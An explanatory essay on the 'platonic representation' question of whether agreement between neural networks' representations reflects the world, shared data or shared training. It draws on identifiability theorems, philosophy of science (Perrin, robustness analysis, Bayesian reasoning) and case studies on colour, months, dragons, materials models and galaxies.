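A statistical model is identifiable if its predictions determine its parameters. Neural networks are not identifiable in this sense, because swapping two units along with their connections leaves every output unchanged. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves a weaker result about the vectors at the last layer before the output.

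Their result covers models that choose among a set of possible answers, such as class labels or next words. Each input x has a vector f(x), each answer y has a vector g(y), and the probability of an answer is

p(y | x) = exp( f(x) · g(y) ) / Σ exp( f(x) · g(y′) ),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. Many image classifiers have this form, and so do language models such as GPT-3. Suppose that two models, (f, g) and (f*, g*), give every answer the same probability for every input:

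1. For any two answers A and B, the ratio of their probabilities is also the same in both models. Taking logarithms removes the sum and leaves f(x) · (g(A) − g(B)) = f*(x) · (g*(A) − g*(B)).
2. If the vectors have M dimensions, collect M such pairs of answers. This gives M linear equations for f(x), with the differences between answer vectors as coefficients.
3. If these differences are linearly independent in both models, one can solve the equations. The solution is f(x) = A f*(x), where the invertible matrix A is the same for every input.

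Two models that make exactly the same predictions have the same representation up to an invertible linear map, provided they meet an independence requirement that Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. Meeting it requires at least M + 1 possible answers, where M is the number of dimensions in the model's representation vectors. Language models usually have far more. GPT-2, for instance, has about 50,000 possible next tokens, and its vectors have at most a few thousand dimensions.

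This is a weaker form of agreement than it may seem, because identical predictions do not guarantee a high score on CKA or on shared neighbours. The network from the first section assigned (0, 0) to a cat, (1, 0) to a dog and (0, 5) to a truck. If we divide the second number of each input vector by 10 and multiply the second number of each answer vector by 10, all the inner products stay the same, so the predictions don't change. But the truck moves to (0, 0.5) and replaces the dog as the cat's nearest neighbour.

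The theorem also requires both models to process the same inputs, choose among the same answers and have last layers with the same number of dimensions. It can help explain why two language models trained on the same text agree, but it does not apply to a vision model and a language model. It has some experimental support where it does apply. Roeder and colleagues report that separately trained models came closer to linear equivalence with more data, larger networks and longer training.

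### When nearly equal predictions are not enough

Real networks never make exactly the same predictions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that the conclusion can fail completely when the predictions are only nearly equal. The paper measures the difference between predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

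The difficulty comes from the unlikely answers. Suppose one network gives a photograph a probability of 0.998 of being a truck, 0.0019 of being a car and 0.0001 of being a ship, and another network swaps the last two. The KL divergence between them is only about 0.005. But the proof by Roeder and colleagues depends on ratios between probabilities, and the ratio of car to ship is 19 in the first network and 1/19 in the second. The first network places the photograph towards the cars and the second places it towards the ships.

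Nielsen and colleagues generalize this construction. They start with a model whose inputs form clusters, each close to the direction of its correct answer, and build a second model by rearranging the clusters together with their answers. Both models still classify every input correctly, but for some rearrangements no linear map turns one model's vectors into the other's. They then lengthen the answer vectors, which makes both models more certain. In one example, the KL divergence between the two models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the length grew from 3 to 18, while a similarity score that is unaffected by invertible linear maps stayed at or below 0.001.

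They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and compressed the last layer to two dimensions to make the clusters visible. In one training run, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two networks performed equally well on test photographs, with average errors of 1.19 and 1.18, but their linear similarity was only 0.55. This shows that networks can perform equally well with different representations. It is not a direct example of the theorem, however, because the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, so their predictions were not close.

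Other conditions can restore the link between predictions and representations. Nielsen and colleagues define a different distance between predictions, based on how the logarithms of the probabilities vary, so that very unlikely answers count too. They prove that if this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε. The CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for this bound to be informative. In a simpler artificial task, wider networks had closer predictions by this measure and more similar representations, as the capacity hypothesis suggests.

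*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) shows that a small KL divergence does limit how much the models' representations can differ if the models also satisfy a boundedness condition. The counterexamples by Nielsen and colleagues need answer vectors of unlimited length, which this condition presumably excludes. The theorems cover only the last layer, and whether similar results hold for earlier layers is an open problem. This matters because many measurements of convergence report the best match among all layers.

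### What the training procedure and the objective decide

If invertible linear maps leave a network's predictions unchanged, something other than the task must determine which version of its representation the network learns. Shi and colleagues prove how this happens in a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses an input x to a shorter vector Ex and then approximately reconstructs x as WEx, where E and W are matrices. Replacing E with VE and W with WV⁻¹, for any invertible matrix V, leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

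In the simplest case, the two matrices are single numbers, e and w, and perfect reconstruction requires e × w = 1. If training proceeds in infinitely small steps, e² − w² never changes. A network that starts with e² − w² = 3.75 ends with e = 2 and w = 0.5, while one that starts with e² − w² = 0 ends with e = w = 1. With several dimensions, the random starting weights cause the network to stretch each direction by a different amount, so two runs end with different distances between the representations of the same inputs.

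More data does not remove this difference, because the starting weights cause it. Shi and colleagues prove that the CKA of two such runs is almost certainly below 1, however many examples they learn from. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, removes the difference. When e × w = 1, the penalty is smallest at e = w = 1, so every run ends there. In several dimensions, weight decay leaves only rotations and reflections undetermined. Even without the penalty, the runs keep the same input directions and differ only in how they stretch them.

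Experiments with linear autoencoders confirmed the main predictions. Under ordinary gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs of runs agreed closely on neighbours, distances or CKA at any sample size. With weight decay, the pairs agreed reliably when trained on 4,096 or more examples. The results were less clear for networks trained on real image categories. With weight decay and 250,000 images, all 96 pairs agreed on both neighbours and distances, as expected. But all 96 pairs trained without weight decay also agreed on neighbours, although Shi and colleagues had predicted they would not do so reliably.

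Shi and colleagues mention a related proof by Liu Ziyin and Isaac Chuang about deeper linear networks. Most of the solutions with the lowest error differ from one another by more than a rotation, but training in finite, noisy steps favours ones that don't. The agreement comes from how the networks learn, since the data alone would permit many other solutions.

The training objective can also determine which relations two networks share. Shi and colleagues compare two contrastive objectives in a small artificial world with a finite number of inputs. Under InfoNCE, a common objective whose ideal solution is the PMI table, a network's inner products approach the logarithm of the ratio between how often two inputs occur together and how often chance predicts they would. Under the spectral contrastive loss, they approach the ratio itself. In the weather example, the PMI values for the three mixed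 pairs are 0.22, −0.59 and −0.88, and the ratios are 1.25, 0.56 and 0.42. Both sets of values rank the pairs in the same order but space them differently.

Shi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, squared distances D in the first network become

2 (1 − exp(−D / 2t))

in the second, where t is a fixed parameter of the artificial world. With t = 1, squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 become about 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73. The two networks agree on the order of all distances and on every set of nearest neighbours, but more data will never make their distances proportional. If both networks use the same objective, this difference disappears.

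In simulations of this artificial world, none of the 96 pairs of learners agreed exactly on the order of distances among just eight inputs after about 270 million examples, but 94 did after about 17 billion. The prediction failed in ordinary networks trained on 500,000 images. All 64 pairs trained with the two objectives disagreed even about nearest neighbours, and allowing for a stretch of the distances removed only 15% of the mismatch left by a linear adjustment, where the theorem implies 100%. A difference in objectives can therefore explain how networks might share neighbours but not distances, but it accounts for little of the disagreement between these networks or between pretrained vision and language models, where Shi and colleagues had found that a stretch removed almost none of the mismatch.

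## When does agreement between networks count as evidence about the world?

Networks could agree because of the world they learn about, but also because they share data or a way of learning. The same problem arises with testimony, where how people came by a description matters more than how many repeat it. If several people give the same description of a burglar, their agreement is good evidence when each saw the burglar separately, but when they all read the description in one newspaper, it is no better evidence than the newspaper report itself.

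### Thirteen routes to one number

Philosophers of science often discuss this inference using the evidence for atoms in the early twentieth century. Avogadro's number, N, is the number of molecules in a fixed amount of any substance, such as 32 grams of oxygen. Anyone who knows N can work out the mass of a single molecule. The physicist Jean Perrin (1926), in *Discontinuous Structure of Matter*, recalled that earlier calculations from the behaviour of gases had put N between 40 × 10²² and 120 × 10²². These results did not convince everyone, because they rested on uncertain assumptions, such as that molecules are spheres. Perrin thought people would be convinced if "entirely different paths" led to the same values.

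Perrin found one such path in 1908. A gas gets thinner with height, and it thins faster if its molecules are heavier. Perrin assumed that tiny visible grains suspended in water behave like very large molecules and so also thin out with height. If oxygen becomes half as dense over 5 kilometres and the grains become half as numerous over a hundredth of a millimetre, then a grain, after allowing for the buoyancy of the water, is 500 million times as heavy as an oxygen molecule. We can calculate the grain's weight from its size and density, and from that the weight of the molecule and therefore N.

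Physicists also estimated Avogadro's number from radioactivity. Radium emits helium atoms, which they could count one at a time. A gram of radium emits about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ of them per year, and the helium collected in that time fills about 39 cubic millimetres, so 22.4 litres, the volume that Avogadro's number of gas molecules occupies, would contain about 62 × 10²² atoms. By 1913 Perrin had listed thirteen determinations of the number, from phenomena as different as the blue of the sky and the glow of a furnace, all between 60 × 10²² and 75 × 10²².

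Mayo (1996), in *The Experimental Basis from Which to Test Hypotheses*, quotes two philosophers on what this agreement shows. Wesley Salmon argued in 1984 that if there were no atoms or molecules, the experiments would be unconnected and their agreement would be "an utterly astonishing coincidence". He concluded that the experiments must have something in common, which he took to be the existence of molecules. Nancy Cartwright had similarly argued that any one of the results might have been an artefact of the experiment, but that it would be strange if thirteen separate artefacts gave nearly the same number.

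Salmon's reading draws on a principle that Hans Reichenbach published in 1956. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* states it for two simultaneous events, A and B, that occur together more often than chance would predict:

Pr(A and B) > Pr(A) × Pr(B).

According to Reichenbach's common cause principle, if events A and B are correlated and neither causes the other, they have an earlier common cause, C. Each event is more likely with C than without it. Once we know whether C occurred, A and B are independent, and Reichenbach described this by saying that C "screens off" A from B.

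Suppose, with invented numbers, that a possible common cause C has probability 0.5, and that each of two networks places wolves close to dogs with probability 0.9 if C holds and 0.1 if it does not. Suppose also that the networks are independent of each other once we know whether C holds. Each network then places wolves close to dogs with an overall probability of 0.5, and both do so with probability 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41, compared with 0.25 if the networks were unconnected. But these probabilities do not determine what C is. C could be that wolves really resemble dogs, or that both networks learned from an encyclopaedia that compares them.

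### What the agreement on N depended on

Mayo accepts that Salmon and Cartwright capture the usual argument for the reality of molecules, but denies that Perrin's experimental success depended on it. Perrin had ruled out experimental artefacts in his work on suspended grains separately from the other phenomena. Without doing so, he could not have obtained a reliable value of Avogadro's number to compare with the values from those phenomena. Researchers comparing networks also need to rule out artefacts, because a similarity score that mostly reflects layer width is uninformative even if many pairs of networks produce it.

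van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, offers a different interpretation. Counting grains is a way of measuring N only if one accepts the kinetic theory, on which heat is the motion of molecules, along with extra assumptions such as the one that grains behave like large molecules. On this view, Perrin showed that experiments could fix the theory's quantities and that different experiments gave consistent values, which is less than proving that molecules exist. *Jean Perrin and the philosophers’ stories* (2020) defends the stronger reading, and argues that the agreement supported both the values and the assumptions behind each determination.

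Even on van Fraassen's interpretation, the agreement is not trivial. Following the philosopher Clark Glymour, he requires that the same measurements could have produced results that refuted the hypothesis. Atomic theory had run into such trouble in the 1820s, when Jean-Baptiste Dumas measured the densities of mercury and sulphur vapour. His results seemed impossible to reconcile with Avogadro's hypothesis that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules.

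Perrin had an equation linking each observed quantity to N. The nearest equivalent for networks is the PMI derivation by Huh and colleagues, but real networks do not meet its assumptions. Without such a theory, agreement between networks is like agreement between two instruments when nobody knows what either one measures. The agreement can still be useful for prediction. Perrin pointed out that eliminating N from the thirteen equations leaves twelve that relate only observable things, so one can use the light from a furnace to predict how fast grains spread through water. Similarly, one network's geometry can help to predict another's, whatever the cause of their similarity.

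### Independent lies

Scientists also use robustness analysis, which compares models that they know to be false, each in a different way. *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach, 2018) traces the best-known early discussion to the biologist Richard Levins, who in 1966 described models that share a biological assumption but make different simplifications. Levins argued that if the models all give the same result, it probably doesn't depend on the simplifications, and "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen credit the philosopher William Wimsatt with explaining, in 1981, what robustness analysis is, why it is valuable and when it works. Wimsatt used the term for comparisons of observations as well as models.

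Wimsatt explains the value of agreement between methods with a short calculation. If n methods each mislead us with probability p, and they fail independently, then all of them mislead us with probability pⁿ. With three methods and p = 0.2, this is 0.008. The probability is this low mainly because the methods fail independently. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a fault that makes every method mislead us, and that the methods otherwise fail independently. The chance that all three mislead us is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or about 0.107, and adding more methods can never bring it below 0.1.

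Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober raised this problem for Levins's models in 1993. Models that share a biological assumption are not independent, so their agreement may only reflect that assumption. *Robustness Analysis* (2006) reports that they also regarded the method as a nonempirical form of confirmation that works only in unusual circumstances. The paper replies that a result that holds across many models can have some confirmation even without direct empirical evidence.

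Neural networks learn from data, so the charge of being nonempirical applies less to them. The objection about shared assumptions still applies, because many networks are trained on the same web pages, with the same architecture and similar methods. Any of these could have the same role as the common biological assumption.

Schupbach doubts that independence is the right requirement, because successful cases in science often fail to meet it. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw grains of pollen jittering in water. He then saw the same motion in other kinds of pollen and in powdered minerals. These experiments all used water and the same way of suspending the particles, among other similarities, so they could have gone wrong for the same reasons. But the other pollens ruled out something peculiar to the first plant's grains as the cause, and the minerals ruled out a vital force in living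 matter. On Schupbach's account, getting the same result with a new method supports a hypothesis when we would expect that result under the hypothesis but a different one under a rival that earlier results hadn't ruled out.

This is a more practical standard for networks, which are never fully independent. For example, a network trained only on pictures from automatic cameras would probably share much of its training method with a language model. Agreement between them would be evidence against the explanation that both had learned from the same web pages, but not against the explanation that their similar training methods had produced the agreement.

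Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that Schupbach's account is harder to apply to models than to experiments. Moving molecules can explain why grains jitter, but a fact about the world cannot by itself explain why several models have the same output. The models must also be suited to detecting that fact, and not just by luck. The same condition applies to the world hypothesis about networks. The resemblance between wolves and dogs explains a network's geometry only if training makes the network respond to that resemblance.

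Harris illustrates the limits of the account with two rooms of possible witnesses to a murder. In one of them, Room B, either everyone saw the murder or nobody did, and all of them have committed to giving the same answer either way. Once an investigator has heard one person, the others' answers add no evidence. Networks that differ only in their random starting weights come close to Room B if their data and training method largely determine what they learn.

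In Room A, at most one person saw the murder, and everyone else can only guess or lie. If exactly one person did and nobody colluded, agreement still supports the accusation, because it makes it more likely that the real witness, whoever that is, names this suspect. Schupbach's account does not cover this case, since the explanation that everybody saw the murder is known to be false. Similarly, agreement could be evidence about the world even if most of the networks were poor guides to it, as long as they had no shared reason to make the same mistake.

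One way to rule out such a reason would be to vary the doubtful assumptions until every possibility is covered. *Idealizations and Partitions* (2021) argues that agreement among idealised models can confirm a hypothesis when their assumptions cover the space of possibilities in the right way. Current networks fall far short of this, because researchers mostly train variations on a few successful designs.

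### Success and truth

Huh and colleagues compare their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that the success of theories is a sign of their truth. If networks are approaching a more accurate representation of reality, they expect the more aligned networks to perform better as well. They found that language models more aligned with the vision model DINOv2 did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. Koepke and colleagues later found that, among newer models, alignment no longer rose with performance in arithmetic.

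Larry Laudan attacked the inference from success to truth in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981). Many theories were successful in their time even though, by present standards, their central terms referred to nothing. One theory treated heat as a fluid called caloric, and another held that light travels through an ether that fills all of space. The ether does not exist, but the theory made good predictions and nineteenth-century physicists widely agreed on it, partly because they shared the assumption that every wave needs a medium.

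Laudan's objection applies to networks because training rewards good predictions, whatever internal structure produces them. Huh and colleagues allow that special-purpose systems may use "effective representations detached from reality", but they expect a wide range of tasks to prevent this in general-purpose systems. That seems plausible, but the ether theory was also broad, and the ether does not exist.

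A common reply to Laudan is that theories keep their structure even when they are wrong about what exists. John Worrall argued in 1989 that Augustin Fresnel's equations for reflected and refracted light survived in James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, although physicists later gave up the ether. This reply suits networks well because the claim about them is already about structure. But it again faces Newman's objection that knowing only the structure of something tells us very little about it.

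### The weight of agreement

Probability theory makes the problem of shared causes precise. Let W be the hypothesis that the structure of the world causes the agreement, and let R be a rival, for example that shared data cause it. By Bayes' theorem,

odds of W against R after seeing agreement = odds before × Pr(agreement | W) / Pr(agreement | R).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Agreement supports W over R only if it is more likely under W than under R. The numbers below are invented, and the last column assumes that W and R are the only possibilities and start out equally likely.

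| Networks that agree | Chance of agreement if W | Chance of agreement if R | Likelihood ratio | Probability of W afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same web data | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 50% |
| Trained on unrelated sources | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 80% |

Agreement among networks trained on the same web data has a probability of 0.9 under both W and R, so neither agreement nor disagreement among them would change the probability of W. Agreement among networks trained on unrelated sources is slightly less likely if W is true, but it is much better evidence for W because it is unlikely if R is true. Disagreement among these networks would lower the probability of W to 20%.

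These probabilities depend on what "agreement" means. Almost any hypothesis predicts that networks will separate animals from vehicles, so such coarse agreement has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Fine agreement about which of a million pictures is nearest to a given one would be stronger evidence if it occurred between networks trained on unrelated data. A version of W that predicts such fine agreement between vision and language models fits the measurements poorly, because the measured agreement is very low. A more cautious version, in which captions and pictures share only coarse information, fits better but is harder to distinguish from competing hypotheses.

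The formula can also mislead us if we multiply likelihood ratios as though every network were a separate witness. Suppose that n witnesses each estimate a quantity, that their errors have the same variance σ², and that the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of the error in their average is

σ² (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

For m independent witnesses it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of witnesses:

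m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models. If the errors of any two had a correlation of 0.5, which is again an invented number, the 78 models would provide as much evidence as 78/39.5, or about two, independent models. A 79th model with the same correlation would add the equivalent of only about 0.0003 of an independent model, while one whose errors were unrelated to the rest would add a whole one. No number of models with a correlation of 0.5 could provide more evidence than two independent models. If the correlation were 0.1, the 78 models would count as about nine.

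This applies to networks only by analogy, because a geometry is not a single number and networks do not all err to the same degree. It is also hard to estimate r, the correlation between the networks' errors, because a high similarity score could reflect shared errors or shared success, and we can't tell which without knowing the correct geometry.

### Predictions that separate the causes

Researchers who don't know r can still compare three hypotheses about why networks agree by changing one possible cause at a time. The world hypothesis is that networks agree because of structure in the things their data record. The shared-data hypothesis is that they agree because their data overlap, or because people selected and described the data in similar ways. The shared-training hypothesis is that they agree because similar architectures and objectives favour similar solutions. The table shows what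 each hypothesis predicts about agreement between networks that differ in only one respect.

| What differs | World | Shared data | Shared training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data source | Stays | Falls | Stays |
| Architecture | Stays | Stays | Falls |
| Objective | Stays | Stays | Falls |
| Environment | Falls | Stays | Stays |

Two data sources are separate records of the same things, gathered in different ways. When the environment differs instead, the data are collected in the same way but the things themselves follow different regularities, as in two simulated worlds with different physics. Continued agreement between networks counts against the world hypothesis only in this second comparison, because a geometry that networks develop in both worlds cannot come from what is distinctive about either.

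These predictions are less clear-cut in practice. Even if the world hypothesis is true, agreement may fall because new data record less about the world, one objective discards features that another preserves, or a small network lacks the capacity to learn the shared structure. The shared-training hypothesis doesn't specify which changes should reduce agreement, since agreement might depend on the architecture but not the objective, or the reverse. A fair test also has to measure how much agreement training adds, because even raw pixel values agree slightly with language models.

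Suppose that the three hypotheses start out equally likely, and that each gives agreement a probability of 0.8 where the table has "stays" and 0.2 where it has "falls" (these numbers are also invented). If networks with unrelated data but similar training still agree, the world and shared-training hypotheses each rise to 44% and the shared-data hypothesis drops to 11%, so this result doesn't help distinguish the first two. If networks with the same data but different architectures and objectives also agree, the world hypothesis rises to 67% and the other two end at 17% each.

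That calculation leaves out a fourth possibility, in which shared data and shared training are each enough to produce agreement. If so, networks would still agree after researchers changed only the data or only the training method, because the other would still be shared. The world hypothesis predicts the same results. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to change the data and the training method together.

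## Does the agreement come from the world or from shared data?

Most of the networks in these comparisons learned from pictures and text on the web. People made nearly all of this material, though much of it records things they did not make. The networks could therefore agree because of those things or because of how people record them.

### Two explanations of the same agreement

A vision model receives grids of pixels and a language model receives strings of letters, which don't resemble each other. If the two models still arrange dogs, wolves and trucks alike, the pattern must come from something that shaped both kinds of data. Under the world hypothesis, the obvious candidate is the world itself. Anders Søgaard, quoted by Ramidi and Scharp, points out that people describing a hike use words like "mountain", "trail" and "camping" together because those things go together in our experience.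 They appear together in photographs of hikes for the same reason. This also explains why Schnaus and colleagues could roughly match the pictures of one dataset with the captions of another, since the two can share a pattern even if the caption writers never saw the pictures.

The shared-data hypothesis emphasises the people who decide what to photograph and what to write about, often with the same interests in mind. Suppose dogs and balls each appear in a tenth of the scenes in a town, independently of each other, so both appear in one scene in a hundred. If people record only the scenes that contain at least one of the two, they record 19 out of 100, nine with only a dog, nine with only a ball and one with both. Dogs and balls each appear in 10 of the 19 records, so chance would predict both together in 28% of them, but they appear together in only 5%. A network trained on the photographs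 and another trained on the written descriptions would both learn that dogs and balls appear together less often than chance would predict, even though this is not true of the town.

Huh and colleagues exclude such cases from their PMI derivation by assuming that each modality records every event. Real records are always selective, which leaves open how much of the measured agreement comes from the selection.

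*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that newer language models still align better with vision models as they become more capable, as long as the captions are clean and informative. We would expect this whether the agreement comes from the world or from shared data, because a better caption contains more information about the scene and also more of what people find worth mentioning. Improving the captions alone therefore does not answer the question. The choice of test items also matters. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a set of vectors depends on the inputs as well as on the network, so the networks alone are unlikely to explain the agreement. If every test picture shows a dog, a truck or a kitchen, the comparison covers only things people like to photograph.

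### Colour: light, eyes or talk?

Colour is a useful test case because we know much about each of the possible causes. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared text-only language models' vectors for colour terms with the positions of those colours in CIELAB, a colour space fitted to human judgements of difference. The two arrangements corresponded, more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. Huh and colleagues later obtained a roughly similar layout from the colours of neighbouring pixels in photographs.

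*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) discusses earlier work reporting that language models arrange hues in a circle, as people do. The circle comes from the three kinds of colour receptor in human eyes and from the way the brain compares their signals. The physics of light alone would not produce it, because wavelengths form a line from red to violet. Purple and magenta join the two ends, although no light of a single wavelength looks magenta.

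Pixels do not provide independent evidence about colour, because cameras are designed around human vision. A camera has three colour filters because people have three kinds of colour receptor, and it records nearly the same values for two lights that look the same to us, even if their wavelengths differ. So when text and photographs agree about colour, the common cause could be the surfaces in the world, or the human eye, which shaped both the cameras and the writers' experience. Text models could also have learned how colours relate from writing about colour, such as descriptions of colour wheels.

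A better test would use images that record dozens of separate wavelengths, or images from a camera with filters matched to the eyes of bees, which see ultraviolet but not red. Regularities that belong to surfaces, such as green leaves growing next to other green leaves, should still appear, but the join between red and violet might not. Laakso and Cottrell gave some of their small networks readings from across the spectrum, but they also trained those networks to produce five human colour names, so their experiment can't settle the question.

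### The circle of months

The months of the year form a circle in many language models, in the right order. Karkada and colleagues explain this with the statistics of text. They begin with word-embedding models, which learn one vector per word from how often pairs of words occur near each other. If P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur together, the inner products of the learned vectors approximate

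M(i, j) = 2 (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)),

which is close to the PMI of the two words. The main assumption is translation symmetry. For months, this means that M depends only on how far apart two months are in the year, so January and March have the same value as June and August. Karkada and colleagues found that this describes Wikipedia well.

The four seasons are a smaller example. Suppose M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. The squared distance between two vectors is 2(1 − M), so neighbouring seasons are at distance 1 and opposite ones at about 1.26. Four points with these distances form a square bent slightly out of the plane. Twelve months form a ring in the same way, with smaller ripples in further dimensions. The general proof uses the fact that a table with this symmetry breaks down into waves. The largest components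 of the vectors are the slowest waves, which go round once per year and trace out the circle.

Years of history do not wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve for them. Karkada and colleagues found such a curve in both word embeddings and large language models. For the 48 contiguous US states, they assumed that the value for two states depends only on the distance between their centres. The main directions they calculated from this assumption resembled those in the models.

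Once we know the co-occurrence table, we can predict the geometry without knowing anything about seasons or maps. In Reichenbach's terms, the text screens off the world from the network. This doesn't settle the matter in favour of the shared-data hypothesis, because the same is true of any record. A photograph screens off its subject from anyone who looks at it later, and we still explain the photograph by the subject. Whether the agreement comes from the world therefore depends on why the text has this symmetry.

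Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia table and recomputed the vectors. With 1,000 dimensions and a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months (excluding "May", which is also a verb) still formed a circle in the right order. The circle remained because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" less often. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

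Karkada and colleagues model this with a hidden variable t, the time of year. Each word i has a peak time tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) (1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is largest at zero. Averaged over the year, the co-occurrence of two words then depends only on the gap between their peaks. Because t affects so many words, deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly changes the result.

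The experiment rules out one version of the shared-data hypothesis, in which the circle comes only from sentences that mention several months, such as lists of dates. Something that varies over the year must influence the whole vocabulary, but the experiment doesn't show whether it is the climate or customs such as holidays and school terms. The circle also doesn't show which months are cold, because the months would form the same circle in Australian texts, where "beach" presumably peaks in December and "ski" in July. Two networks trained on texts from opposite hemispheres could therefore have identical circles even if they associate cold with different months.

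*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the mathematics to other symmetries. In one example, the symmetries of transposing and inverting musical chords lead to the circle of fifths, which musicians use to arrange keys. The regularity here is in how composers write, though acoustics influences what they find pleasant. The theory treats months and chords the same way, so we can't tell from a geometric pattern in a network whether nature or custom produced it.

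### Dragons

Ramidi and Scharp object more directly that networks also agree about things that do not exist. In a network trained on English, the vector for "dragon" is similar to those for "serpent" and "monster". In a network trained on Portuguese, the vector for the word meaning "dragon" is likewise similar to those for "serpente" and "monstro", and pictures of dragons are similar to pictures of serpents and monsters, even though no dragon ever caused a text or a picture. They add that Huh and colleagues treat all data as observations of events, while many texts and images are not observations of anything. They make a related point about words such as "the" and "if", which do not seem to be about the world, and about qualities such as felt warmth, which may depend on the perceiver.

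A defender of the world hypothesis can reply that the agreement about dragons tracks a real practice, since people have long told stories about dragons and painted them. Stories and paintings are events too, with statistics like any others. Ramidi and Scharp hold a similar view. They think the shared structure comes from patterns in how people experience the world, and that a word need not be about anything in the world so long as it belongs to a system of representations people created while dealing with the world. Real animals also affect where models place "dragon", since people describe dragons as having scales, wings and claws.

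This reply succeeds only by counting human practices as part of the world, which weakens the contrast between the two hypotheses. If a practice of description can give "dragon" a stable place in a model's representation without any dragons, it might do the same for "wolf". Agreement between pictures and texts would look the same whether wolves or stories about wolves had produced it. To tell which one did, researchers need records that do not depend on the practice, such as photographs of wolves taken by automatic cameras.

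Ramidi and Scharp also recommend comparing networks trained on data from different cultures. Dragons traditionally bring good fortune in China, so a network trained only on Chinese texts might place "dragon" further from "monster". If the place of "dragon" varied between cultures much more than the place of "wolf", this would suggest that real wolves help to fix the place of "wolf".

### Data from people on one planet

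Even machine-made recordings depend on the people who designed the machines. Ramidi and Scharp note that ordinary photographs capture only the wavelengths people can see, usually from eye level, and that the common JPEG format discards details people seldom notice. Audio equipment samples sound at rates chosen for human ears. Brain scanners pick up the signals researchers consider relevant.

They also worry that all our data come from Earth, with its particular gravity, light, atmosphere and living things. An intelligence from a very different planet might develop representations that do not align with ours. The structure our networks share would then be common to everything on Earth but not to the whole universe.

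The second worry limits the world hypothesis but doesn't contradict it. If networks agree because things on Earth fall down and plants need light, they have learned structure in the world, though perhaps only in our part of it. Human design and selection are a bigger problem because they are a rival explanation for the same agreement. The best way to test that explanation is to look at data that depends much less on human description.

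### Molecules and materials

In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models from chemistry, materials science and biology. Some receive a molecule as a string of characters listing its atoms and bonds. Others receive the position of every atom in space, and most of these learned to predict energies and forces. The rest include protein models and general language models. The researchers gave the models the same structures and scored their agreement with a version of CKA restricted to near neighbours.

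Models with the same kind of input agreed strongly. String models and models of atomic positions agreed less, but their scores were still higher than the best published scores between vision and language models. Models of protein sequences and models of protein structures agreed nearly twice as well as the best of these pairs. Materials models that predicted energies more accurately were also more similar to the most accurate one, UMA Medium. Edamadaka and colleagues take this to suggest that the models "learn a common underlying representation of physical reality".

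Some of their other results fit the shared-data hypothesis better. On materials similar to those in the training data, the models grouped by training set rather than by design. For example, eSEN models trained on the OMat24 dataset were closer to EqV2 models trained on OMat24 than to eSEN models trained on another dataset, MPTrj, even though eSEN and EqV2 have different designs.

On large molecules unfamiliar to most of the models, the pattern reversed, and the models grouped by architecture. Almost all of them performed poorly and gave very similar representations that lacked important chemical information, so their high agreement meant that they were failing in the same way.

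The training sets also overlap a great deal. Most of the materials models were trained on some combination of OMat24, MPTrj and sAlex. UMA Medium was also trained on OMat24, and Edamadaka and colleagues measured accuracy on OMat24 materials. A model trained on OMat24 could therefore be both more accurate on the test and more similar to UMA Medium without any general convergence. Shared data can't be the whole explanation, because the trend also appears within families of models trained on the same data.

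The energies in these datasets also share a source of error, because they come from simulations that use versions of PBE, a standard approximation to quantum mechanics. A network that fitted the energies perfectly would learn the approximation's errors too. The protein comparison is less independent than it looks, because some of the models, such as ESM3, learned from both sequences and structures.

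The strongest evidence for the world hypothesis comes from comparing string models with models of atomic positions. Molformer learned from strings in two databases of molecules, while the Orb models learned from atomic positions in simulated materials, yet they arrange small molecules in partly similar ways. Because the models differ in data, input and training task, this comparison can separate the world from the two rival causes. But small molecules are unfamiliar to the Orb models, and the other results show that agreement on unfamiliar inputs can be shallow. The models might simply be sorting molecules by size and by the elements they contain, which are real but very coarse properties.

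### Galaxies

Another advantage of astronomy is that researchers can check the networks against known physical quantities. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) gave images of galaxies from three surveys to ten families of models, nearly all trained on everyday pictures or text. They tested how well a linear readout could recover three properties from the models' vectors: the galaxy's redshift (which indicates its distance), the total mass of its stars and the rate at which it forms new stars relative to that mass.

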